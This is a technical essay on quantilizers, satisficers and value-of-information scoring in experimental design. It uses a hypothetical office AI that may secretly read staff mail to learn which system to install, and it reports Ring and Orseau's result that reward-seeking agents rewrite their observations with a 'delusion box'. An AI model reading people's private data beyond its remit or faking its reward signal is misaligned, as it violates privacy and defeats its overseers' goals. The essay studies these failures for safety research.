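Mildness can even increase the value of information. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, are equally likely to be chosen in ordinary practice. C suits everyone and always scores 1. A and B each score 0.8 if staff need that system and 0 otherwise.

A maximizer installs C and has no reason to investigate. A quantilizer with $q=2/3$ installs C only half the time, and the rest of the time it installs the better-looking of A and B. Without reading the mail, its expected payoff is the average of 1 and 0.4, or 0.7. Reading the mail raises this to the average of 1 and 0.8, or 0.9. The mail is worth 0.2 to the quantilizer and nothing to the maximizer.

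A quantilizer has to spread its choice over several actions, and information helps it avoid the bad ones. Designers who quantilize the final decision but still let a maximizer choose the experiments could therefore end up with an AI that reads mail in a case where a full maximizer would not.

### What the proof takes for granted

The base distribution has to stay the same after every result. If it represents what careful people would do in the circumstances, it may change with what they have just learned, or with how they learned it. Return to the four installations, and suppose that careful people who had secretly read staff mail would stop and report the breach 80% of the time, which pays 0, and choose each installation 5% of the time. With $q=0.5$, the AI's expected payoff after reading the mail is then only

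$$\frac{0.05\times 1+0.05\times 0.6}{0.5}=0.16,$$

compared with 0.5 if it had never looked. The mail is now worth −0.34, and software that correctly predicts the final decision will avoid it.

This could be a useful safeguard, since it makes improperly obtained information hard to exploit. But it fails once $q$ drops below 0.16. At $q=0.05$ the AI always installs the full edition of the right system after reading the mail, and the mail is worth 0.5 again. Designers would also need to know what careful people do after taking an action they rarely take.

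The AI must also predict its own later choice correctly. Skyrms makes the same point about Good's theorem with a "compulsive loser", who learns correctly from an experiment but then picks the action with the lowest expected payoff. In the four-installation example, this agent would expect 0.3 without information and 0 with full information. An ordinary quantilizer would more likely mispredict its choice by using standard software that assumes it will maximize expected payoff after the experiment. That software would value the mail at 0.5 instead of 0.3 in that example, and at 0 instead of 0.2 in the three-system one.

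Another assumption is that the experiment doesn't change the thing being studied. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is by lighting it, which uses it up.

Good's theorem can also fail for an agent that calculates expected payoffs by treating its own choices as evidence about the world. Skyrms describes two boxes, a transparent one holding \$1,000 and an opaque one holding \$1,000,000 or nothing. A fairly reliable predictor has put the million in only if she expected the agent to leave the \$1,000 behind. The agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. But it would presumably refuse a free look inside that box. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. The proof for quantilizers has the same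 limit, because step 1 requires each action's expected payoff to be linear in belief.

### Satisficers and the point where search can stop

A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) considers payoffs that are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. For example, a house seller might accept any offer of at least \$15,000. Simon's decision maker first picks out some satisfactory outcomes, then gathers information only about the actions that might lead to them. The search ends when the decision maker finds an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, since more information cannot then improve the choice.

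Simon tried the method on two chess positions, looking sixteen moves ahead, and examined fewer than 100 of the roughly $10^{24}$ legal lines of play. But the search can stop only once the searcher is certain that the outcome will be satisfactory, and an AI acting in the world will rarely have that certainty.

A threshold $t$ on expected payoff is more practical. In the original office problem, installing at once has an expected payoff of 0.5, running the trial 0.9 and reading the mail 1. An AI with $t=0.5$ may install a system immediately, but it may also read the mail, since the rule neither encourages nor discourages gathering more information. With $t=0.85$ it has to investigate, and either the trial or the mail is acceptable.

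At $t=0.95$ a single trial is no longer enough, and only the mail qualifies. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) makes the general point that satisficing becomes equivalent to optimizing when the threshold is so high that only the best option meets it. If the AI could repeat the trial, three trials would also qualify, with an expected payoff of 0.972.

How much pressure the threshold creates depends on which acceptable plan the AI picks. Suppose it picks each acceptable plan in proportion to how often careful staff would. With $t=0.85$, it reads the mail 1.25% of the time, the same rate as a quantilizer with $q=0.8$ choosing among experiments. With $t=0.95$ and a single trial, it reads the mail every time. Raising the threshold by only 0.1 therefore increases the selection factor from 1.25 to 100.

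Good's theorem doesn't carry over to satisficers. Take the three systems again, with a threshold of 0.7 and a random choice among acceptable installations. Before any experiment only C is acceptable, so the AI gets 1. After reading the mail it also accepts whichever of A and B staff need, and its expected payoff falls to 0.9. The mail is worth −0.1 to it. Even so, the AI may read the mail, because a plan with an expected payoff of 0.9 passes the threshold. (These satisficer calculations are also derived here.)

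Research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, shows that a satisficer can limit its exploration if it tolerates some doubt. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) simulated a learner that was content with an average reward of 2.5 when the best option averaged 4. Lowering the standard did not end exploration by itself, because the learner still had to be certain that an option met it. A finite amount of exploration was enough when the learner could also accept a set level of uncertainty.

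*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) proves that if some option meets the threshold, an algorithm can keep its expected total shortfall below a fixed amount, however long it runs. Testing for a while and then committing permanently to one option doesn't achieve this, because a small chance of having chosen a bad option adds to the expected shortfall in every later round. These results limit how much reward the learner misses by exploring, but they don't prevent a satisficer from choosing a harmful experiment.

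### Capped goals reward another check

Capping the payoff is a weaker limit than setting a threshold on expected payoff. As with the pink car, success is never quite certain, so a plan that makes it slightly more probable always ranks higher. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by Nick Bostrom, makes a similar point about information, that an agent that wants only ten paperclips always gains by becoming more certain that it has ten.

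Even then, a check is worth something only if a bad result would change what the agent does. Suppose the office AI has installed a system and is 99.9% sure it is the right one. If a check catches 90% of mistakes, with no false alarms, and the AI can fix the mistakes it catches, the probability of success rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, so the check is worth 0.0009. If the AI could no longer change the installation, the check would be worth nothing.

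A second, independent check of the same kind is worth 0.00009, and each further check is worth a tenth of the one before. If checks carry no penalty, an AI that maximizes this capped payoff never has a reason to stop. With a small explicit penalty of 0.0001 per check, it runs only one, and it would run only four even if the right installation were worth 1,000 times as much.

The harder problem is which check the AI runs. If reading everyone's mail would catch every mistake, that check raises expected payoff by 0.001, which is 0.0001 more than the ordinary check does. A maximizer therefore reads the mail if its objective penalizes neither check. An AI with a threshold of 0.95 already meets it at 99.9%, so it needs no check, though its rule still permits one.

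## Whether relevance to a goal raises or lowers the pressure

Tying the score to a goal changes which experiments score highest, but not the rule the AI uses to choose among them. That rule determines how much more often the AI runs the top-scoring experiments than careful people would. If the office AI scored experiments by how much they reveal about everything, it would read device logs instead of staff mail. But if it always picked the logs, it would still be taking the experiment with the highest score, so replacing the goal with mere curiosity wouldn't necessarily make the AI milder.

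It can still change the selection factors. The table below compares three scores under two rules. The strict rule takes the top-scoring experiment. The looser rule picks among all experiments with at least 80% of the top score, in proportion to how often careful staff would choose each one. If those experiments make up a share $b(N)$ of ordinary practice, the looser rule gives each of them a selection factor of $1/b(N)$.

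| Score | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Information about everything | Logs, factor 5 | Logs, factor 5 |
| Information about which system staff need | Mail, factor 100 | Mail, factor 100 |
| Value of information | Mail, factor 100 | Trial or mail, factor 1.25 |

Replacing information about everything with value of information raises the largest factor from 5 to 100 under the strict rule, but lowers it from 5 to 1.25 under the looser rule. It falls under the looser rule because the trial has 80% of the mail's value and careful staff run trials often. So relevance to a goal can raise or lower optimization pressure. It can make a rare experiment the best one, and can also make several experiments almost equally good, which lowers the pressure only if the rule allows near-best choices.

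### Information gain as a forecaster's payoff

In the middle row of the table, even the looser rule always leads to reading the mail. The trial provides 80% of the mail's value but only 53% of its information about the right system. The percentages differ because information gain is the value of information for a forecaster. Abdulsamad and colleagues, whose main subject is a design method robust to a faulty model, set out this argument and credit it to Bernardo's 1979 work.

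Suppose the action that follows an experiment is to announce a probability distribution $r$ over the possible values of the unknown $\theta$. The payoff is $\log r(\theta)$, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the truth. For a forecaster with belief $p$, the expected payoff is

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log r(\theta)=-H[p]-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r).$$

The last term, the KL divergence of $p$ from $r$, is never negative, and it is zero only when $r=p$. The best announcement is therefore the forecaster's honest belief, with an expected payoff of $-H[p]$. Putting this payoff into the formula for the value of information gives

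$$\mathrm{VOI}_{\log}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[-H[p(\theta\mid y,\xi)]\big]+H[p(\theta)]=\mathrm{EIG}(\xi).$$

In the office, a forecaster without any data announces 50/50 and expects a payoff of −1 bit. After the trial, announcing 90/10 has an expected payoff of −0.469 bits. Exaggerating to 99/1 would lower that to −0.677 bits, because the penalty for being wrong is so large. The expected payoffs of the two honest announcements, 50/50 and 90/10, differ by 0.531 bits, which is the trial's information gain.

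Maximizing expected information gain is therefore also hard optimization, with knowledge as the goal instead of an installation. The mail stands out so much because the logarithmic payoff rewards the last step to certainty far more than the installer's payoff does. Neither the forecaster's payoff nor the installer's accounts for staff privacy.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world optimally, without a teacher or arbitrary rewards. This agent is a useful test case because it has no other goal that an experiment could be relevant to.

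Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares four idealized agents based on AIXI, the reward maximizer. Each agent takes the action with the highest total expected future utility. They differ only in what counts as utility and how they weight the future. One agent collects rewards, another tries to reach a goal, a third tries to predict its next observation, and the fourth tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) confirms that the implementations of later knowledge-seeking agents differ from the reward maximizer only in their utility functions. These agents therefore still maximize expected utility without an external goal.

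Knowledge seeking has a safety advantage. Ring and Orseau give their agents access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The reward agent uses it to set its reward signal to the maximum, and does so by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists if it would otherwise average half the maximum reward. The goal-seeking agent produces observations that look like success, and the prediction agent feeds itself a predictable sequence. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explains that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, since it already knows whatever it would introduce. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and the result for the knowledge seeker strictly covers only a version that already knows how its environment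 works.

Converting everyone's files to system A's format also raises the score if an AI scores plans by the final installation, but not if it scores experiments by what they reveal about staff's original needs. Relevance to a goal makes this kind of tampering more attractive.

Early knowledge seekers had a different flaw. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent could mistake noise for information, so it might stare at a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) attributes this flaw to agents that seek entropy, or hard-to-predict observations. A flip of a coin known to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit, but seeing the result teaches an agent nothing about how its world works. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced entropy with expected information gain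 about the environment. They showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

A trap in this sense is a situation in which the agent can no longer learn. Harming somebody else need not be a trap, and reading a mailbox leaves the AI free to keep investigating. The office AI that seeks information about everything avoids reading the mail only if it is limited to a single experiment. After the logs, it would gain 1 bit from the mail and 0.531 from the trial, so the mail is its second choice. The AI that maximizes value of information reads the mail first and then stops, because nothing else could change which system it installs.

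A goal can also give an agent a reason not to investigate. In their paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent that weighs knowledge against other things can leave such a question open, as AIXI does when it stops exploring. A pure knowledge seeker's only reason to avoid a fatal jump is the learning it would miss afterwards.

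A curious agent can also explore only occasionally. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, one of the asymptotically optimal agents, which explores through sequences of actions called "expeditions". Inq is more likely to take the next step of an expedition when it expects to gain more information from that expedition, up to a limit that falls with the expedition's length. The limit is 1/2 for a single step and 1/1,100 for each step of a ten-step expedition. This randomness limits how often Inq explores, but Inq still follows the most informative expedition it can find of any given length.

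### When relevance makes the search easier

Goal relevance might lower the pressure because a decision usually depends on only part of what is unknown. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* gives the example of choosing a treatment for a new patient. To choose well, the doctor needs good predictions of how that patient would respond to each treatment, but doesn't need to know every parameter of the underlying model. The paper therefore scores experiments by value of information, updated after each result.

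When an AI ignores irrelevant facts, an ordinary experiment can score as well as an intrusive one. Suppose a questionnaire would settle which system the office staff need. Reading the mail would settle it too, but would also reveal 20 bits of private facts. An AI that seeks information about everything scores the mail at 21 bits and the questionnaire at 1. Both have a value of information of 0.5, because the private facts don't help with the installation. If careful staff use the questionnaire 49 times as often as they read mail, an AI that breaks the tie in the same proportion reads the mail 2% of the time. However, if the questionnaire were only 99% reliable, its value would be 0.49, and a strict maximizer would read the mail every time.

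Go and colleagues looked for ranges of nearly equal designs in three simulated problems. In their method, GoBOED, the later decision $g$ has a cost $J(g)$ and must respect limits $c_j(g,\theta)\le 0$ that depend on the unknowns. After a result $y$, the cheapest acceptable decision costs

$$J^*(y,\xi)=\min_g J(g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho\big[c_j(g,\theta)\big]\le 0\ \text{ for every } j.$$

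The function $\rho$ turns uncertainty about a limit into a single requirement, for example that the limit must hold with 90% probability. The method then picks the design with the lowest average cost:

$$\xi^*=\arg\min_\xi \mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[J^*(y,\xi)\big].$$

The method finds that design by following the gradient, which is the change in expected cost for a small change in the design. The design affects what the experimenter will believe afterwards, and those beliefs affect the cost of the decision. Beliefs that are irrelevant to the limits don't affect the cost, so in the paper's theorem, irrelevant uncertainty doesn't lead the method to adjust the design. The theorem covers only linear combinations of the unknowns and omits the part of the full gradient that accounts for how the design changes the probabilities of the results.

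In the source localization problem, the experimenter places one sensor on a 7 × 7 grid to locate a source, but only the source's vertical coordinate matters for the decision. Information gain about the full position peaks sharply in the center of the grid. The error in the vertical coordinate is low along a broad horizontal band, so many sensor positions are nearly as good as the best.

The other two problems involve choosing when to take a single measurement. In the epidemic problem, the experimenter counts infections on one of 15 days, then sets quarantine rates that contain the outbreak at the lowest economic cost. In the drug problem, the experimenter measures the drug's concentration in a patient's blood at one of 24 hourly times, then chooses the smallest dose that will work without exceeding a safe peak. The last two columns of the table are not from the paper, and they assume that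 ordinary practice would use each time equally often.

| Problem | Best time by information gain | Near-optimal range for the decision | Factor for one exact time | Factor for a random pick from the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Day 5 | Days 7–11 | 15 | 3 |
| Drug dosing | Hour 17 | Hours 15–23 | 24 | 2.7 |

Here, an experimenter who picks any day from 7 to 11 loses almost nothing and needs a selection factor of only 3. GoBOED does not use this leeway, since its search settles on day 10 and hour 22.

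The evidence that these ranges are wider than those for information gain is weaker. Go and colleagues give no matching ranges for information gain in the two timing problems. They also note that measuring on days 7 to 11 loses little information, and that hours 22 and 23 provide about as much as hour 17, so the information curves must be fairly flat in places too. In simulated cases where no quarantine rate or dose could satisfy the limits, they filled in the average cost of the other cases, which could also distort the comparison by making poor measurement times look closer to good ones.

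Their tests also involve a single measurement and a convex decision problem, which has no separate local optima where a search can get stuck, and they assume the stated goal is correct. In each timing problem, all the options are the same harmless measurement taken at different times. The results support the idea that goals can leave room for milder choice, but they don't show how often the near-optimal range would include experiments like reading the mail, or contain only such experiments.

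### Fixed goals and goals chosen later

Whether information or goal relevance is the better guide may depend on when somebody chooses the goal. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies agents that act in many short episodes, in a world with a limited number of states, and must learn where each action leads. The paper measures regret, the total expected reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the world from the start.

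Each agent adds an exploration bonus to its estimate of an action's value, so that it keeps testing actions it has rarely tried. In Bayes-UCBVI, the bonus depends on how uncertain the agent is about how much reward the action will lead to. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, it depends on how much the agent expects to learn about where the action leads.

With a fixed reward, a plain information bonus shrinks too fast. After $N$ tries, the typical error in an action's estimated value is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, while the expected information from another try is proportional to $1/N$. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 makes the error 10 times smaller and the bonus 100 times smaller. An agent that happens to underestimate the best action early on may therefore never try it again. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a world with four states and two actions where this happens with probability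 at least 1/24. The expected regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, as it would if the agent never learned.

Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it by the range of possible values fixes the problem. Regret then grows only with the square root of time. The regret bound is still higher than the one for Bayes-UCBVI, by a factor of the square root of the number of states an action can lead to. With nine such states, it is three times as high. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference could be smaller, but the theory gives no reason to prefer information gain when the goal is fixed.

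The ranking reverses when an adversary chooses each new goal after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI's regret can then grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. A bonus based on one goal is reliable for any goal chosen in advance, but not for a goal chosen because the agent's estimates happen to be bad for it. The adversary has the same advantage as a proposer that keeps rewriting a harmful experiment until one version passes the screen.

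The corrected information bonus protects the agent against every goal at once, because knowledge of where actions lead doesn't depend on the reward. But in some worlds with $S$ states, any agent that doesn't treat past goals as evidence about the world has about $\sqrt S$ times as much regret as it would with a fixed goal, or about ten times as much with 100 states. Older methods that track uncertainty about all transitions at once give similar protection, so the corrected bonus has this advantage only over goal-based bonuses.

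This comparison varies what the agents' scores reward, not how hard the agents pursue those scores. The main agents take the action with the highest total of estimated value and bonus, except for the standard form of active inference, which adds some randomness. Regret also counts only the stated reward, so an agent could have low regret and still do a lot of unmodelled harm. The plain information bonus's failure doesn't make it safer, because an agent that stops testing the best action may have settled on a harmful one.

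The result about changing goals matters more for safety than its use of an adversary might suggest. Kandemir and Çelikok show that Bayes-UCBVI can also fail when a rule sets new goals using only the agent's own data. Designers who correct an AI's goal after watching what it does are doing something similar, though they aren't looking for the goal it is least prepared for. If they expect to make such corrections, they have a reason to gather information that is useful beyond the current goal.

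### Errors in the goal

When experiments are scored by their value to a goal, any mistake in the goal affects which experiment is chosen. Suppose the designers tell the office AI to install the faster of two systems, but what matters is keeping records secure, which exactly one of the systems does. Assume for now that speed and security are unrelated. A speed test shows which system is faster and a security audit shows which is secure, so each provides 1 bit. By the stated goal, the speed test is worth 0.5 and the audit is worth nothing, so the AI will never choose the audit over the speed test.

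This is the downside of the theorem about GoBOED, because uncertainty that is irrelevant to the stated goal may be what people should care about most. An AI that sought information about everything would at least have no preference between the audit and the speed test. If it ran the audit and people saw the result, they might notice that the goal was wrong.

Accurate information can also make a wrong goal more harmful. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the faster system is the insecure one. Without an experiment, the AI picks at random and installs the secure system half the time. After the speed test, it always installs the faster system, which is secure only 20% of the time. If the test were right only 90% of the time, the AI would install the secure system 26% of the time, so the more accurate test does more harm. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only the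 payoff that the decision maker is maximizing.

Choosing the experiment by information gain doesn't solve this if the AI still uses the wrong goal to make the final decision. Suppose the AI runs the security audit instead and learns which system is secure. It infers that the insecure system is probably faster and installs that one. The audit helps only if people see the result and change the goal before the AI acts.

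Ring and Orseau use a simple example to show how easily a stated goal can go wrong. Someone who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot will soon learn to drive in circles because that earns the most reward. They conclude that making a utility function work as intended may take a lot of effort in a complicated world, and that only the knowledge-seeking agent, of the four they consider, behaves as designed.

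But someone also has to specify what counts as knowledge. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), knowledge is an objective quantity only once the designers have chosen a class of models and a prior over them. An AI whose models leave out the real source of its data can therefore calculate a high information gain for an experiment that teaches it very little.

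## What hard selection does when the model of the experiment is wrong

Every score for an experiment is calculated from a model of what the experiment would produce, usually by rough simulation. Both the model and the simulation can be wrong. Statisticians have measured some of the effects of choosing the highest-scoring experiment anyway, and their results are the closest counterpart to Goodhart's law in the choice of experiments.

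### The winner's estimate is too high

Suppose 1,000 designs would each yield exactly 1 unit of information, and a simulation estimates each yield with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.2. If an AI picks the design with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 1.65. The AI loses nothing by picking that design over another, because all are equally good, but it expects about 65% more information than it will get. If running the design takes resources worth 1.2 units of information, the AI will run it at a loss. The estimate would average about 1.35 if the AI picked at random from the top tenth, and 1 if it picked at random from the whole list.

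The choice gets worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose 900 designs each yield 1 unit, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Another 100 designs each yield only 0.8, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate averages about 1.16 among the 900 and about 1.30 among the 100. A maximizer therefore picks one of the worse designs about 97% of the time, although they are only a tenth of the total. A random pick from the top-scoring tenth of all designs is one of the worse designs about 9% of the time.

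More simulation reduces these errors, but slowly. The basic estimator that Rainforth and colleagues describe simulates many possible results, then runs a second batch of simulations for each one to estimate how surprising that result would be. On most problems, its typical error falls at best with the cube root of the computation, so halving the error takes at least eight times as much computation.

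Abdulsamad and colleagues measured how noisy estimates affect the choice of design in a regression problem with ten adjustable settings. They recorded regret, the gap between the true score of the chosen design and the best possible score. Ordinary optimization had an average regret of 0.327 with 16 simulated results per estimate and 0.282 with 256. Their alternative, which spreads its choice over designs and penalizes departures from a uniform distribution, had regrets of 0.077 and 0.018 respectively. In a second problem, the ordinary method checked every design and took the one with the highest estimate, and its regret was again higher and more variable.

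The improvement probably came more from a better search than from mild selection, because the penalty was very weak. At the setting used, the method's formula makes a design about 22,000 times more likely than another whose estimate is just 0.00001 lower.

### The model chooses the data and then interprets them

Extra simulation does not help when the model used to score experiments is misspecified, meaning that it does not match the real process that produces their results. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, point out that the experimenter relies on the model twice, first to design the experiment and then to draw conclusions from it. As in ordinary data analysis, a wrong model leads the experimenter to misinterpret the data. But here it also affects which data the experimenter collects, so the chosen experiments may never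 produce the observations that would expose the mistake.

Suppose an experimenter can take measurements anywhere between −1 and 1 and believes that the result $y$ is a straight-line function of the position $x$, when in fact $y=x^2$. Rainforth and colleagues note that expected information gain about a line is always highest at the two ends, whatever the prior, so the experimenter measures only there. Both ends give $y=1$. The experimenter therefore fits the flat line $y=1$ and grows more confident with every repeat, although the true value in the middle is 0. The squared error, averaged over the whole range, is 8/15, or 0.533. Measurements at random positions would eventually lead to the line $y=1/3$, with an error of 4/45, or 0.089, a sixth as large.

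Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) study this effect in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. Active learning bias means that a model trained on actively chosen data predicts worse, on the cases people care about, than the best version of that model would. They find that the bias appears when the model is misspecified, grows with the degree of misspecification, and shrinks if the experimenter assumes noisier observations. They also find this pattern in a simulated experiment on learning people's preferences with a nonlinear model.

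For linear models with a known noise level, the results of the experiment cannot correct the design. Sloman and colleagues show that the best next position to measure depends on the earlier positions but not on what the experimenter observed there. The experimenter could therefore write out the entire optimal sequence before taking any measurements, and it would be the same whether the model was right or wrong.

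In other models the design does respond to the data, but Rainforth and colleagues write in their review that adaptive design still occasionally fails catastrophically, getting stuck on similar queries and producing a poor dataset. They explain that Bayesian methods express uncertainty within a model but not doubt about the model itself. As a source for these failures, they cite a 2017 preprint by Benjamin Vincent and Tom Rainforth about a toolbox for psychology experiments. According to Rainforth's doctoral thesis, *Automating Inference, Learning, and Design using Probabilistic Programming* (2017), those experiments study how delay and uncertainty affect the value people place on rewards. In *Alpha testing announcement*, a forum post about a later version of the software, Vincent wrote that the preprint was undergoing major revision into two papers. The review gives no failure rate, so it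 is evidence that the problem occurs but not of how common it is.

Barlas and colleagues illustrate a similar failure in a simulation where an experimenter searches for two hidden objects by measuring signal strength at chosen points. Standard design soon concentrates its measurements around the objects when the model is right. But if some measurements are corrupted and the model does not allow for that, standard design explores poorly and fails to locate both objects.

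### Expected gain and real gain

Expected information gain is a forecast that the model makes about itself. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, separate it from what the experimenter really gains. Write $p$ for the experimenter's model and $p^*$ for the true process. Their expected generalized information gain is

$$\mathrm{EGIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p^*(\theta,y\mid\xi)}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid y,\xi)}{p(\theta)}\right].$$

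The experimenter still updates with the wrong model, but the results now come from the true process. Unlike expected information gain, this quantity can be negative, in which case the experiment makes the experimenter's beliefs worse on average.

This can happen with the office trial. Suppose the AI believes that the trial is right 90% of the time, so it always forecasts a gain of 0.531 bits and a value of 0.4. The real figures depend on the trial's true accuracy:

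| True accuracy of the trial | Real gain in bits | Real value for the installation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.214 | 0.3 |
| 70% | −0.103 | 0.2 |
| 60% | −0.420 | 0.1 |

Below an accuracy of about 73%, a forecaster does better ignoring the trial, because the penalty for being confidently wrong outweighs the benefit of being right more often. The installer still gains even from a trial that is right 60% of the time, because it usually points to the better choice. The same misspecification can therefore make an experiment harmful by one score and only less useful by another.

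The AI could also run a second test, which is right 80% of the time and which it models correctly, for a gain of 0.278 bits. A maximizer picks the trial because it expects to gain 0.531 bits from it. If the trial's true accuracy is 70%, the maximizer loses 0.103 bits instead of gaining the 0.278 bits from the second test.

Catanach and Das propose another measure, expected discriminatory information, of how well an experiment can reveal that the model is wrong. It compares the results the model predicts with those the true process would produce. One run of the office trial scores zero, because it points to A half the time whatever its accuracy. Two runs with separate groups of staff supply about 0.22 bits of evidence against the model if the true accuracy is 70%, because the AI expects them to agree 82% of the time and they agree only 58% of the time.

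The experiment with the highest expected information gain may not be the best at revealing errors in the model. In one simulation, two masses on springs move together, but the experimenter's model includes only one of them. A sensor that measures only the known mass's velocity has the highest expected information gain, but a sensor that measures a mixture of position and velocity is better at exposing the missing mass.

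In another simulation, Catanach and Das added a sensor output to a model of an F-16 aircraft. Some designs were about four times as sensitive to errors in the model as others, while expected information gain varied much less, so accepting slightly less expected information made the design substantially more robust. Both measures require the true process, which nobody knows, so Catanach and Das average over plausible alternatives or calculate how quickly the real gain changes as the model's assumptions shift.

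### A game against nature

Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the unknown true process as an opponent. The experimenter first chooses a probability $\pi(\xi)$ for each design. "Nature" sees these probabilities, but not which design the experimenter then draws. It chooses the process $q$ that generates the unknown and the data, aiming to minimize the experimenter's information gain.

With no restrictions, nature would make the data independent of the unknown, and no experiment would teach anything. The paper therefore gives nature a budget $\rho$, which limits how far the real process can depart from the experimenter's model:

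$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta,y\mid\xi)\,\|\,p(\theta,y\mid\xi)\big)\Big]\le\rho.$$

The budget applies to the average over designs, so nature can spend most of it on sabotaging the informative ones.

To solve nature's problem, the paper replaces the budget with a price $\beta$ for each unit of departure from the model. A high price corresponds to a small budget and so to more trust in the model. Setting $\alpha=\beta/(1+\beta)$, which lies between 0 and 1, gives each design a robust expected information gain. For results that can take a limited number of values, it is

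$$I_\alpha(\xi)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\Big[\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi)^\alpha\Big]^{1/\alpha}.$$

This becomes the standard expected information gain as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and every design's gain falls to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 0. In between, the robust score penalizes designs whose gain varies widely between results.

The same calculation changes how the experimenter should learn from the data. The best response to the worst case is a tempered posterior, proportional to $p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi)^\alpha$, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. In the office example, the trial moves the AI from 50% to 90% confidence under Bayes' rule. With $\alpha=0.5$ it moves the AI only to 75%, and the trial's robust gain is 0.322 bits instead of 0.531.

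Selection is still hard under the new score. For a given penalty, the experimenter's payoff is an average of robust gains over the designs that might be drawn, and an average is highest when all the probability is on the best design. So the experimenter has no reason in this game to randomize. Abdulsamad and colleagues randomize because their estimates are noisy. When randomizing is rational more generally is a separate question.

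### Robust scores in simulations

The approach was tested on two small problems where the scores could be calculated exactly. In the regression problem, the experimenter assumes normally distributed noise, but the real noise produces more extreme values. In the A/B test, which compares the success rates of two versions of something, the real counts vary more than the model expects. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of the final estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments.

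| $\alpha$ | Regression, random design | Regression, optimized design | A/B test, random design | A/B test, optimized design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

Optimized designs had smaller errors in every row. Optimizing the design mattered far more than tempering the posterior in the regression problem, but less in the A/B test. In the A/B test, a random design with any of the tempered posteriors had a smaller error than the standard optimized design with ordinary Bayesian updating. Optimizing the design gained little in that test unless the experimenter also tempered the posterior to give the data less weight.

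A more cautious score can also lead to a more unusual design. In an A/B test with 100 people, maximizing the standard score puts 41 of them in the first group. With $\alpha$ at 0.147 or below, maximizing the robust score puts all 100 in the second group. If careful experimenters normally split people about evenly, maximizing the robust score departs further from ordinary practice than maximizing the standard one.

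Barlas and colleagues start from a more general way of discounting data. They replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss $\ell_\theta(\xi,y)$, which says how badly each possible value of the unknown fits the result, and use the posterior

$$\pi(\theta\mid \xi,y)\propto \pi(\theta)\,e^{-\omega\ell_\theta(\xi,y)}.$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $\omega$ is a learning rate that controls how much the data count. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is the tempered posterior again, with $\omega$ in place of $\alpha$. Other losses give less weight to results that look like outliers. The Gibbs expected information gain scores a design by the average change in belief under this rule, weighting possible results by how much the experimenter trusts them instead of by how probable they are.

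The two robust scores can lead to very different experiments. Abdulsamad and colleagues applied both to the 100-person A/B test with $\alpha=0.147$. The design chosen with the Gibbs score had 39 people in the first group, while the design chosen with their own score had none. The errors were similar, at 0.076 and 0.071.

Barlas and colleagues compared methods on four simulated problems. They ran each problem under three conditions, with a correct model, with outliers in the data, or with the wrong kind of noise. One problem involved five choices of timing in a study of drug concentrations. With outliers or the wrong noise, their method often predicted best, but when the model was correct, it learned too slowly and fell behind standard design. In the search for hidden objects, their method did better than standard design when the data had outliers. When the noise differed only slightly from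 what the model assumed, standard design did well.

They also tested whether robust analysis is enough when standard methods have already chosen the data. In the regression problem, this combination predicted worse than using the robust method for both steps. This supports the idea that misspecification harms both the choice of data and the analysis, since better analysis could not fully make up for poorly chosen data.

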